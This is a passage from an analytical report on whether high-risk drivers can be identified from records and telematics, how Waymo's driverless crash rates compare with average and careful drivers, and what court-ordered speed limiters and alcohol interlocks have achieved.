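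The largest study is the Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), which recorded more than 3,500 American drivers. *Behavior-based Predictive Safety Analytics* (Engström, Miller and colleagues, 2019) used its data to compare two consecutive three-month periods. In the first, 25% of drivers accounted for 80% of the total rate of crashes and near-crashes. Only 40% of these high-risk drivers were still high-risk in the second period, while 18% of the other drivers had become high-risk. The first group was therefore more than twice as likely to be high-risk later, but 57% of the high-risk drivers in the second period had been low-risk in the first.

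Luck explains some of this concentration, since many drivers will have no events in three months whatever their risk, but it can't explain all of it. *Crashing Left vs. Right* counted 3,737 crashes and near-crashes in SHRP 2, involving 1,748 of 3,545 participants, or 49%. If all participants had been equally likely to have each event, about 65% would have had at least one. If their risk had followed a gamma distribution with shape 1, as in the worked example, about 51% would have, so the example's spread of risk is roughly realistic. But this comparison doesn't adjust for how far each person drove, and most of the events were near-crashes.

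Near-crashes are an imperfect substitute for crashes. In the SHRP 2 data, drivers' questionnaire scores for traffic violations and sensation-seeking correlated at around 0.2 with near-crashes but only 0.02 to 0.1 with crashes. Engström and colleagues suggest that aggressive driving may lead more often to near-crashes, while crashes may result more from inattention when something unexpected happens.

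One attempt to predict which drivers would crash failed. In a test on 738 drivers whose data had not been used to build the model, it identified none of those who crashed, yet it was 80% accurate because about 80% of the drivers didn't crash. When the task was to identify drivers who had a crash or near-crash, the model found 72% of them and classified 62% of all drivers correctly. The published results imply that labelling every driver as having had one would have been correct about 56% of the time.

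### What past violations predict

Violations are much more common than crashes, so a few years of violation records contain more information. Suppose drivers average one ticket every two years, with the same inequality as in the worked example. A three-year record then gets a weight of 60% instead of 13%. Tickets can measure quite well how prone someone is to getting tickets, but this helps predict crashes only if the people who get more tickets also crash more.

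Driving records can identify risky drivers to some extent. *A systematic review of statistical models and outcomes* (Slikboer, Muir and colleagues, 2020) covered 20 studies of about 2.4 million people and found that past offences and crashes help to predict fatal and serious crashes. Earlier research it cites found that repeated violations, such as speeding or ignoring road signs, raise the risk of a crash, especially when they lead to a suspended or revoked licence. But most of the 20 studies had weak statistical methods, and many never tested their models on new data, which tends to make predictions look better than they are.

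*Predicting Crashes Using Traffic Offences*, a meta-analysis, cites correlations between offences and crashes ranging from −0.2 to 0.5, and Californian data in which past convictions predicted later crashes slightly better than past crashes did. Slikboer and colleagues cite research in which repeated crashes were the stronger predictor. Both findings could be true, since repeated crashes are much better evidence than a single crash, but very few drivers have them.

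Even an extreme offence can be hard to interpret. Slikboer and colleagues cite a study of illegal street racing, in which only 3.7% of offences led to a crash and none of the crashes were fatal, as evidence that risky offences don't always raise the risk of serious crashes. But 3.7% is high compared with ordinary driving. A driver who makes 1,000 trips a year and crashes once in 20 years crashes on one trip in 20,000. The police may hear about some races only because they ended in a crash, though, which would inflate the figure.

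A driver's record also depends on how speeding is enforced. Streetsblog NYC found that vehicles with 16 or more camera tickets in 2025 received 8.2% of all camera speeding tickets but only 1.8% of the speeding tickets that police wrote. Camera tickets in New York put no points on a licence, so a court that looked only at driving records would miss many of the city's most persistent speeders.

### What telematics adds

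Telematics records how someone drives, including speed, hard braking and time of day, so an insurer can estimate a driver's risk before a crash or a ticket. *Cost-sensitive Multi-class AdaBoost for Understanding Driving Behavior with Telematics* (2020) compared a model using 10 traditional variables with one using 49 traditional and telematics variables, and the larger model predicted claims better.

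Mao and colleagues measured how much data on driving style improved a crash-risk model in 3,440 SHRP 2 drivers, of whom 810 had at least one crash, including minor ones. The basic model used age, gender, personality tests, driving hours and self-reported violations and crashes. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.742, meaning it gave a driver who crashed a higher score than one who didn't about 74% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5. Adding rates of hard braking, acceleration and cornering raised the AUC only to 0.752.

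Telematics helped more in identifying the riskiest drivers. Of the 344 drivers whom the basic model ranked as the riskiest 10%, 187 had crashed. A model that used telematics and was tuned for this purpose raised that number to 211, or 61% of the group, whereas 24% of all drivers had crashed. This improvement is useful for a programme with few devices to hand out, but 599 of the 810 drivers who crashed were still outside the riskiest 10%.

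These figures probably overstate how well telematics identifies risky drivers. The driving data and the crashes came from the same months, so the study didn't test whether hard braking predicts later crashes. Mao and colleagues also chose the thresholds for hard braking that gave the best results on these drivers, and they caution that volunteers may not represent drivers in general.

Models that predict which drivers will make a claim rely in large part on how much people drive. *Nightly Automobile Claims Prediction from Telematics-Derived Features* (2022) compared several of these models. The full model had an AUC of 0.70, and so did a model that used only measures of exposure, such as distance and number of journeys. Models that used only driving behaviour never had an AUC above 0.6.

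Expected insurance claims can be a misleading guide to whose driving to automate, because they depend on how far a person drives, while user risk is harm per mile. A careful driver who crashes once per million miles and drives 30,000 miles a year will have more crashes on average than a reckless one who crashes ten times per million miles but drives only 2,000. If the machine crashes twice per million miles, automating the careful driver would do harm, even though an insurer would rightly expect more claims from that person. Distance affects the size of the gain or loss from automation, but not whether the machine drives more safely than the person.

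Individual predictions are also very uncertain. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) used synthetic telematics data to predict how often drivers would file insurance claims. For one driver who often drove in the evening rush hour, the model predicted 0.22 claims a year, with an upper bound of 0.39 at 80% confidence. An agency that automated driving for everyone predicted to exceed 0.3 claims a year would leave this driver in control, even though the driver's true rate could be well above that limit.

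Most telematics scores predict how often people crash but not how badly, according to *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency-Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* (2026). People may also drive differently when they know a device is recording them, so a score may not describe how they would drive without it.

### Lasting risk and passing states

Prediction is hard partly because the same person can be more dangerous at some times than at others. Engström and colleagues distinguish lasting personal factors, such as personality and experience, from temporary ones, such as sleepiness and mood, and from the situation on the road. A driver's record mostly helps identify the lasting factors.

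Sleepiness is one temporary factor. Official American statistics attribute only 1% to 2% of crashes to it, but *Prevalence of Drowsy Driving Crashes* (Owens, Dingus and colleagues, 2018, as reported by Safe Home Alabama) found a higher share. It used video of drivers' faces just before crashes, from a naturalistic study of more than 3,500 people. Based on the share of time that drivers' eyes were closed, it found drowsiness in about 9% of all crashes and nearly 11% of the more serious ones. A meta-analysis of 70,098 drivers, cited in *Convergent validity of video-based observer rating of drowsiness*, found that drowsiness doubles the risk of a crash.

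Temporary states such as drowsiness can have lasting causes. Wheaton, Shults and colleagues (2014), in *Drowsy Driving and Risk Behaviors*, analysed a survey of 92,102 American adults, 4% of whom reported falling asleep while driving. Earlier research they cite found that this was more common among people who snore or usually sleep six hours or less. Similarly, a conviction for drunk driving is evidence of a habit, although only a breath test can show whether the person is drunk now.

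Other risks fade over months. Guo, Simons-Morton and colleagues (2014) followed 42 newly licensed teenagers. Their rate of crashes and near-crashes fell from 9.2 per 10,000 kilometres in the first three months to 5.8 by the end of 18 months. A restriction based on their first three months would soon be stricter than the risk warranted for many of them.

A policy that automates driving for people with bad records will take over many trips they would have driven safely, and miss trips on which someone with a clean record is drunk or half asleep. It makes more sense to measure temporary states like these as they occur than to predict who will be in them. A camera that spots closing eyes can trigger a warning or an emergency stop for any driver, though it has to detect the danger within seconds.

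## Are self-driving cars safer than careful drivers, or only than average ones?

Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes on city streets than the average human driver, and probably fewer than careful drivers too. The comparison with careful drivers depends on estimates, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober, rested and attentive. There is too little evidence to settle either comparison for deaths, freeways or other companies' cars.

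The choice of benchmark can reverse a policy, because a machine that is safer than drivers are on average may still be more dangerous than most of the drivers it would replace, as in the earlier example of 100 drivers.

### Crash and claims data

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the crashes that operators of driverless cars must report to American regulators with police records of human crashes in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways and counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human count of injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police.

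Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied this method to eleven types of crash over 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in 15 injury crashes of that type, where average drivers would have had about 404.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, checked Waymo's record by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the 22% that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. Of these, 64 were crashes of driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. They compared these 64 with about 900,000 police-reported crashes of human drivers over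 222 billion miles.

Insurance claims offer another check, since liability claims depend more on who was at fault. Waymo cites two studies by Di Lillo and colleagues with the reinsurer Swiss Re. The first found no bodily injury claims, but it covered only 3.8 million miles.

| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Lillo and colleagues, first study | 3.8 million | Property damage claims | 76% |
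| Di Lillo and colleagues, second study | 25 million | Property damage claims | 88% |
| Di Lillo and colleagues, second study | 25 million | Bodily injury claims | 92% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police-reportable crashes | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Injury crashes | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Injury crashes | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% (85–99%) |

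The intervals for Waymo's own figures are approximate. They are based on its crash counts and treat the human rate as exact. The last row compares about 3 crashes with an expected 58.

Even a comparison with average drivers depends on which drivers are averaged. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes explains an increase of less than 50%. Much of the remaining gap probably reflects location, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy districts where its taxis work, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than Waymo's benchmark and 76% fewer than Teoh and colleagues' benchmark. But for all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35%. In Austin, where the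 sample was small, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human one.

### How a careful driver would compare

Teoh and colleagues point out that their human benchmark includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it shows how people actually drive rather than how well they could drive.

*From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) cites Goodall's estimate that "model" drivers, who are sober, rested, attentive and cautious, crash at two-thirds of the general rate. The human rate in the IIHS study was 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, so a careful driver's rate would be about 2.7. Waymo's rate was 1.28, less than half of that. In San Francisco, however, the rates were nearly the same: a careful driver would have about 1.60 crashes per million miles, and Waymo had 1.56.

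Waymo does better on injuries. If the same two-thirds ratio applied to injury crashes, a careful driver in San Francisco would have 0.85 per million miles, compared with Waymo's 0.31. But this may overstate Waymo's lead. Drinking and speeding make crashes worse as well as more common, so careful drivers could have a bigger advantage over average drivers in injuries than in crashes overall.

Similarly, the safest 84% of drivers in the 100-Car study had about half the average rate of crashes and near-crashes, assuming everyone drove the same distance. Waymo's police-reportable crash rate was about a third of the human average. The two rates include different events, but a typical safe driver seems unlikely to match Waymo across the cities where it operates.

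Other people cause most of Waymo's crashes, which also limits how much safer than Waymo any driver could be. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. A driver who made no mistakes but still had the other 54 would crash only 16% less often than Waymo. This estimate is rough because the judgments depend on the companies' own descriptions, and a skilled driver can sometimes avoid being hit. A car that brakes oddly can also contribute to a rear-end collision without being its main cause. Still, Waymo's cars struck another car from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, while they were struck from behind 40% less often, a reduction that could have been due to chance.

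Trained drivers who drove Waymo's cars by hand for 14.4 million miles to collect data had 45% fewer bodily injury claims per mile than ordinary drivers, although the confidence intervals overlapped. The 92% reduction for driverless cars implies about a seventh as many claims per mile as the trained drivers had, but the two figures cover different mileage. Di Lillo and colleagues also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and the reductions were almost as large, at 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury. This mostly rules out newer safety equipment as the explanation, but it is weaker evidence about careful driving because reckless people also buy new cars.

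Waymo also uses a computer model of a driver who is never drunk or drowsy and is always looking at the danger. It calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Engineers can compare how the modelled driver and Waymo's software would respond to the same emergency, to test whether the software avoids collisions better than an alert person once a danger appears.

The model starts with an emergency, so it can't show how often alert drivers get into one. Someone who slows down near a school may avoid the emergency altogether. The model also doesn't provide a crash rate for real roads because, as Waymo acknowledges, nobody knows how many miles people drive while alert. Waymo has also simulated its software in fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other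 driver. Human drivers had failed to avoid these crashes, so the result doesn't show how the software would compare in emergencies that people usually handle well.

### Deaths and the RAND estimate

Critics of Waymo's safety record focus on deaths. In January, Zipper (2026) noted in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, although the company wasn't directly responsible for either. Americans drive around 80 million miles per death. The Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman told Zipper that simple division therefore gives Waymo a higher death rate than the average driver.

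Two crashes are too few to support that conclusion, and Raifman agreed that Waymo hadn't driven enough miles to draw a clear one. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from about a seventh of the average to more than four times the average. The calculation also compares Waymo's fatal crashes per mile with deaths per mile for all drivers. Many fatal crashes involve several vehicles, so the average car is involved in a fatal crash more than once per 80 million miles.

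A single crash can change the results when the sample is small. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, describes a San Francisco crash in which a person driving a Tesla at 98 miles an hour hit a line of cars at a red light. The impact killed someone in one of the cars and pushed that car into an empty Waymo. A report circulating in New York makes a statistical case that Waymos are more dangerous than the city's professional ride-hail drivers, and according to Miller, this crash supplies a third of that case.

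In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concluded that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. To show with 95% confidence that they are safer than average, they must drive about three times the average distance between deaths without a fatal crash. At one death per 80 million miles, that is 240 million miles, which is the lower end of RAND's range.

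Waymo has now driven that far, but not without a fatal crash. With two fatal crashes, the same test requires about 500 million miles, and each additional one raises the requirement. RAND's range extends so high because proving a small improvement takes far more driving than proving a large one. The engineer Phil Koopman, cited by Zipper, estimates that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles, more than seven times Waymo's total.

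Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone, so it combines them with serious injuries. Zipper objects that data on serious injuries are more likely to be missing. That is a fair concern, since Waymo leaves out cases where it can't get a police report. But even if it had missed as many serious crashes as it counted, the reduction would still be about 90%.

A self-driving car could prevent minor crashes without preventing deadly ones. Scanlon and colleagues warn about this because fatal crashes involve a single vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist, or cars travelling in opposite directions more often than minor ones do. Waymo's results are encouraging for two of these types. It has had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes where average drivers would have had 72, and 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where they would have had 93. The numbers for head-on crashes are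 still too small to draw a conclusion.

### Other objections to the comparison

The comparisons leave out freeways, so they can't show whether Waymo is safer there. Human crash rates on freeways also vary a lot by city. Scanlon and colleagues found 0.7 injury crashes per million freeway miles in Phoenix and 2.4 in Atlanta. A self-driving car with a rate of one per million would be safer than the average driver in Atlanta but not in Phoenix.

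Even within cities, Waymo has tended to use slower streets. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage data by speed limit, so they couldn't adjust for this. Crashes at lower speeds do less damage, so slower roads, rather than the software, may explain some of the reduction in injuries. Waymo's cities also don't get much snow, so a planner in a snowy region would need new evidence, whether or not the local drivers are careful.

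Zipper also quotes the engineer Henry Liu, who said he had not seen an unbiased and transparent analysis of the technology. The IIHS study, published six months later, largely answers this objection, though it still relied on Waymo for the mileage. The 68% reduction would disappear only if the true mileage were less than a third of what Waymo published. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids relying on mileage by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crashes per mile. Its results are consistent with the large reductions that Kusano and colleagues found in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but it can't show how often the cars crash without mileage data.

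Empty taxis make the injury figures look better, since they have nobody inside to be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study, 31 had no occupants. But crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

Software changes are harder to deal with. Koopman argues that companies should restart their count of miles after each major update, because an update could make the cars much more dangerous. Waymo replies that dividing the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics. Its reduction in injury crashes has been stable, at 80% over the first 7.1 million miles and 82% over 271.3 million. This suggests that past updates didn't make the cars much more dangerous, but a future update still could.

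In reply to Zipper, The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* argues that Waymo's cars endanger people 80% to 90% less often on a wide range of measures. The evidence supports that reply for injury crashes on city streets but is inconclusive about deaths.

Zipper's last two objections would apply even if the cars were safer. One is that convenient taxis will lead to more driving. If automated cars are 20% safer but total driving grows by 30%, crashes rise by 4%. With 82% fewer injury crashes, driving would have to grow more than fivefold before injury crashes increased, so this objection is much weaker against Waymo than against a car that is barely safer than average.

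The other objection is cost. Zipper argues that speed limiters, traffic cameras, smaller vehicles and safer streets could prevent deaths sooner and more cheaply, and notes that Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a year with no pedestrian or cyclist deaths and no robotaxis. Waymo replies that cities can take these measures as well, and that private investors pay for its cars. That reply works as a defence of allowing robotaxis, but it is a weaker defence of requiring everyone to use one, because the public would then pay, and speed limiters for the worst speeders might prevent more deaths for the same money.

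### When people keep some control

In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety predicted that self-driving cars might prevent only about a third of crashes unless they put safety before riders' preferences. It reasoned that automation would prevent crashes that happen because a driver misses a hazard or is incapacitated, but that many others come from choices such as speeding, which a car might copy to please its riders.

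Waymo's 68% reduction is about twice the forecast figure, but it doesn't refute the forecast. Waymo designs its cars to obey the speed limit and requires passengers to wear seat belts, so the cars largely meet the forecast's condition. A privately owned car that let its owner choose a faster, more aggressive driving style would better test the pessimistic half of the forecast. The forecast also concerned the share of all crashes that automation could prevent, whereas Waymo's figure compares crashes per mile while most other cars still have human drivers.

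Drivers keep much more control with partial automation, such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, than with driverless cars, and must supervise the system at all times. Earlier research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found no clear safety gain from partial automation. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) keeps these systems separate from Waymo's results because supervising a car is monotonous, drivers' attention fades and many trust the technology too much.

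*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that automated test cars with a human safety driver crashed about as often in San Francisco as cars that people drove themselves. Companies have to report even trivial contacts in testing, which makes the supervised cars look worse. But supervising the car was the safety drivers' job, and an owner on the way home from work may well be less attentive.

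Partial automation can also fail to help the people who most need it. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 10 dangerous mistakes per million miles, and each causes a crash unless the driver catches it. A careful driver who would crash once over that distance without the system catches 95% of the mistakes, leaving 0.5 crashes, half as many as before. A reckless driver who would crash six times without it catches only 40%, and so still crashes six times.

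Real risky drivers may have this problem, since, as described earlier, drivers at high risk of crashing perceived hazards less well when they took over from an automated car. A driver who is drunk or half asleep can hardly supervise the car. Courts that assign automation to dangerous drivers and insurers that give discounts for automated miles therefore need to know whether the car depends on its driver to catch its mistakes. If it does, Waymo's crash record is not evidence that the car is safe.

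## What have laws aimed at high-risk drivers achieved?

Laws that put speed limiters in dangerous drivers' cars are the closest real examples of automating by user risk, but they are too new to show whether they prevent crashes. Virginia's programme, the first to cover a whole state, had 90 devices installed after three months. Alcohol interlocks, which stop a drunk person from starting a car, have a much longer record. They cut repeat drink-driving by about two-thirds while installed, but the effect disappears once they are removed.

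### How a court-ordered speed limiter works

*States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026) reports that Virginia's device connects to the car's onboard computer and stops the car from accelerating past the limit, but can't brake or shut off the engine. WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* describes a demonstration in which the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor. An alarm sounded, and the car stayed at 25 miles an hour on one street and 45 on another.

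The limiter doesn't prevent all speeding. It can't brake, so drivers must slow down themselves when they enter a zone with a lower limit. It also doesn't enforce the changing limits in school and construction zones, according to the *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program (ISAP) Client Portal* of VASAP, the state agency that runs the programme. Drivers can override the device twice per trip, and Hurd reports that each override allows an extra 5 miles an hour for 30 seconds.

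Accounts differ on how strict the device is. The Royal Examiner puts the cut-off at about 10 miles an hour over the limit, while VASAP tells drivers they can't exceed the limit at all. Patrick Hope, the legislator who sponsored the law, tried a version that allowed 9 miles an hour over and called that "probably too fast", according to Governing's *Vehicle Speed-Limiting Technology Gets a Foothold in State Law*.

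The device can also make mistakes, which is a form of machine risk. Hurd reports that some Virginia users described satellite errors that placed their car on a different road. If a limiter on a 65-mile-an-hour highway registers a parallel street with a limit of 35, the car could slow down in fast traffic.

Drivers pay for the programme unless the court or the agency finds them too poor to pay. VASAP charges $50 a month for monitoring, and the device supplier can charge up to $100 for installation and $130 a month for the lease. Six months costs up to $1,180 for one car. Every car the person drives needs a device, including rental and work cars.

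The device must send its log to the state within 24 hours of collecting the data, and a technician must inspect it every 60 days. Tampering with the device can lead to up to 12 months in jail, according to WTOP's *Virginia will be 1st state to order reckless drivers to install speed-limiting devices*. Hurd reports that one driver is already in trouble for tampering.

### Who has to install one

The American laws differ mainly in what triggers them and in whether a driver can refuse.

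| Place | Who is covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. | Drivers convicted of aggravated reckless driving | Passed in 2024; launch delayed into 2026 |
| Virginia | Drivers convicted of reckless speeding or racing, or with many demerit points | Running since July 1, 2026 |
| Washington State | Drivers suspended for reckless driving, or for repeated violations that include excessive speeding | Starts January 1, 2029 |
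| Georgia | Drivers aged 21 or over who are suspended for reckless stunt driving | Starts July 1, 2028 |
| Illinois | Drivers with two offences in a year | Signed in June 2026 |
| New York | Vehicles with 16 or more speed camera tickets in a year | Enacted in the 2026–27 budget |

Virginia judges can order a speed limiter for 60 days to six months after a conviction for reckless speeding, and for six months to two years after one for racing. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program established* (2025), a driver convicted of racing for a fourth time can be given five years with the device instead of losing their licence for five years. Drivers who collect 18 demerit points in 12 months choose between a 90-day suspension and nine months with a limiter.

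Washington, D.C. has a stricter law, which covers reckless driving at 30 miles an hour or more over the limit, or at 20 over if the driver also injures someone, hits another vehicle or does at least $1,000 of damage. The device stays in the car for one year after a first conviction, two after a second and three after a third. Drivers can't wait out the penalty by not driving, and each violation adds 60 to 120 days, according to DC DMV's *ISA Program Frequently Asked Questions*. The city pays for the first year after a first conviction if the driver's income is no more than 150% of the poverty line, under the Code of the District of Columbia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program*.

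It is unclear whether the D.C. programme has enrolled anyone. DC DMV (2025), the city's motor vehicle department, announced a launch on October 1, 2025, and several news reports treat the programme as running since then. But the department's director told the city council in February that budget changes had delayed it (Robinson (2026), in *Agency Performance Oversight Hearing on Fiscal Years 2025-2026*). The council passed a fix on February 3, but that act was due to expire on June 2, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

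Washington State lets suspended drivers drive if they use a speed limiter, as Axios' *Speed-limiting tech coming for high-risk drivers in Washington* (2025) explains. Judges there can also require a limiter as a condition of probation or pretrial release, according to IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance in Washington* (2026).

Georgia's limiter permit is optional too. The governor vetoed an earlier bill because it lacked the infrastructure to apply the penalty consistently (Kemp, 2025, *Veto Messages and Signing Statement*), then signed a new one in 2026. The new law, Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 160*, sets up licensing for the businesses that install the devices. Drivers lose the permit if they tamper with the device or commit any moving violation. The law also refuses permits to drivers under 21 and to those with a suspension for a crash that hurt or killed someone. Those drivers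 may have the most to gain from a limiter, so excluding them makes sense only if suspension keeps them off the road.

Illinois requires a speed control device after two offences in a year (Miletich, *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers*). As in Washington State, the device lets repeat offenders keep driving (Streetsblog Chicago, *Pritzker signed “Stop Super Speeders” law*, 2026).

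New York's law is the only one that uses camera tickets, so it can reach drivers the police have never stopped. Families for Safe Streets, which campaigned for these laws, expects it to cover about 10,000 drivers a year (*A Record-Breaking Year*, 2026). The law applies only in New York City, according to Hurd.

Most of these laws apply only after a driver has built up a record, and a driver's record is a weak predictor of crashes. Washington State's law honours four people killed by a teenager who hit their minivan at 112 miles an hour. He had wrecked two cars in the previous year, but the law probably wouldn't have covered him because he got no speeding ticket for either crash, as McMurray (2025) reported in *Virginia, Washington and Georgia want judges to force dangerous drivers to install car devices*.

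Governing reports that a Brooklyn driver who killed a mother and two of her children in 2025 had nearly 100 traffic violations over two years, but only 18 were for speeding in a school zone. If she had no other speed camera tickets, New York's new law would have covered her only if at least 16 of those 18 had come within a single year.

### Results so far

In the first three months of Virginia's reckless driving program, courts and the motor vehicle department made 145 referrals, and 90 devices were in use at the end of that period (Harmon, 2026, *Virginia reckless driving program installs 90 devices in first 3 months*). That is 62 devices per 100 referrals, but the share of people who complied could be lower, because some drivers need several devices, or higher, because others had only just received their orders.

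These numbers are far too small to show an effect on crashes. Suppose each of 90 drivers would normally crash once every four years, which is five times the average rate in the earlier worked example. Together, they would have five or six crashes in three months. Even if the limiter prevented half of them, chance could easily explain the difference.

A larger programme will still need a good comparison group, because regression to the mean will make the limiter look better than it is, and judges may give limiters to the offenders they trust most. Virginia's rules may provide such a group. A judge there must order either a limiter or a suspension for driving above 100 miles an hour, but both are optional at lower speeds. Researchers could compare drivers caught just above and just below 100, as long as police and prosecutors don't often round the speed down to spare someone.

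The main American trial of the device so far involved ordinary city employees. In August 2022, New York City began testing limiters in 50 of its own vehicles. Over the first four months, the vehicles stayed within the programme's speed limits 99% of the time and hard braking fell by 36%, according to Government Fleet's *NYC Speeding, Hard Braking Program Deemed Success*. The 99% figure shows that the device works, but its benefit is hard to judge without knowing how often the same vehicles used to speed. City employees who know that their employer is watching also have less reason to bypass a limiter than a convicted street racer does.

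Government Fleet reported in October 2025 that the city was satisfied enough to extend the technology to more than 7,000 vehicles. The program treats one employer's drivers uniformly instead of selecting them by risk.

### Is a limiter better than a suspension?

Supporters argue that a limiter lets people keep driving to work and is harder to ignore than a suspension. They often add that about 75% of suspended drivers keep driving.

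The recent sources for this figure don't identify the research behind it. Families for Safe Streets calls it an estimate, Governing credits "some research", and a Washington State legislator cited unnamed studies to McMurray. The figure seems to come from Californian research on suspended drivers from the 1960s to the 1980s, which later writers summarised as "up to" 75%. Much of that research concerned drunk drivers. Today many Americans lose their licences for other reasons, such as unpaid fines, and these drivers may behave differently.

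Observation suggests that the share of suspended drivers who keep driving varies widely from place to place. McCartt, Geary and Berning (2003), in *Observational Study of the Extent of Driving While Suspended for Alcohol Impaired Driving*, had observers watch first-time offenders travel during their suspensions. Of the offenders seen travelling, 88% drove in Milwaukee and 36% in Bergen County, New Jersey. So 75% is plausible for some groups of suspended drivers, but it doesn't apply to suspended drivers in general.

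Even a high rate of driving while suspended doesn't show that suspensions fail. Ross and Gonzales (1988) surveyed offenders in New Mexico for *Effects of License Revocation on Drunk-Driving Offenders* and found that about two-thirds had driven while suspended, but many said they drove less and more carefully.

Whether limiters prevent more crashes than suspension depends heavily on how much suspended drivers reduce their driving. Suppose 75 of 100 suspended drivers keep driving but cover only half their usual distance, so that suspension eliminates 62.5% of the group's driving. If all 100 drove their full distance with limiters instead, the limiters would have to cut crashes per mile by more than 62.5% to do better. If the 75 didn't reduce their driving at all, a cut of just over 25% would be enough.

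A limiter is unlikely to prevent 62.5% of anyone's crashes, because it doesn't stop drunk driving, phone use or running red lights. Axios reports that speeding played a role in 30% of fatal crashes in Washington State from 2015 to 2021. The share must be higher among people convicted of extreme speeding, but probably not for their minor crashes.

But a limiter can stay in place for longer than a suspension. Virginia drivers with too many demerit points choose between a 90-day suspension and nine months with a limiter. With the same assumptions, the suspension eliminates about 21% of the group's driving over the nine months, so the limiter prevents more crashes if it cuts crashes per mile by more than that, which is a much more realistic target. By contrast, a judge who replaces a six-month suspension with six months of a limiter may be making the roads less safe, though the offender keeps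 a job.

Letting drivers choose between a suspension and a limiter may also mean that the limiters go mainly to people who would otherwise have stayed off the road. Someone who intends to obey a suspension may accept the limiter to keep driving legally, but someone who intends to ignore the suspension can refuse the limiter and drive as before. Virginia suspends anyone who doesn't reply to the offer within 30 days, so drivers who ignore official letters also end up without a limiter.

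Hurd reports that offenders tend to prefer a limiter to a licence that allows only commuting. That shows they find the limiter acceptable, but it's also a reason to check whether they would have driven less with the restricted licence.

### What alcohol interlocks show

An ignition interlock makes the driver pass a breath test before the car will start. Virginia began studying interlocks in the late 1980s and has required them since 2012 for every drink-driver with a restricted licence, as Boleman notes. As with speed limiters, the questions are whether the device works, whether the improvement lasts and whether offenders install it.

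*Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers with Multiple Alcohol Offenses* (Beck, Rauch and colleagues, 1999) reports the best trial, which randomly assigned 1,387 repeat offenders in Maryland to an interlock programme or to the usual treatment. In the first year, 2.4% of the interlock group committed another alcohol-related traffic offence, compared with 6.7% of the others. Random assignment matters because drivers who volunteer for an interlock may already want to stop drinking and driving.

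*Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 15 studies. In the typical study, drivers had 67% fewer repeat arrests while the interlock was installed. After it was removed, they reoffended about as often as drivers who had never had one.

If speed limiters follow the same pattern, Virginia's orders of two to six months are short. In WTOP's report, retired judge Michael Cassidy asked what happens when a suspension ends. The outcome may be no better when a limiter order ends. D.C.'s rule of adding time for each violation is sensible because it keeps the device in the cars of people who are still trying to speed.

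Interlock laws also appear to reduce deaths, especially when they cover all offenders. *Impact of State Ignition Interlock Laws on Alcohol-Involved Crash Deaths in the United States* (Kaufman and Wiebe, 2016) found 15% fewer alcohol-related crash deaths in states that required interlocks for everyone convicted of drunk driving than in states with weaker rules. *State Alcohol Ignition Interlock Laws and Fatal Crashes* (Teoh, Fell and colleagues, 2018) compared three types of interlock law with having none. The number of drunk drivers in fatal crashes was 3% lower with a law for repeat offenders only, 8% lower if the law also covered people with very high alcohol levels, and 16% lower if it covered all offenders.

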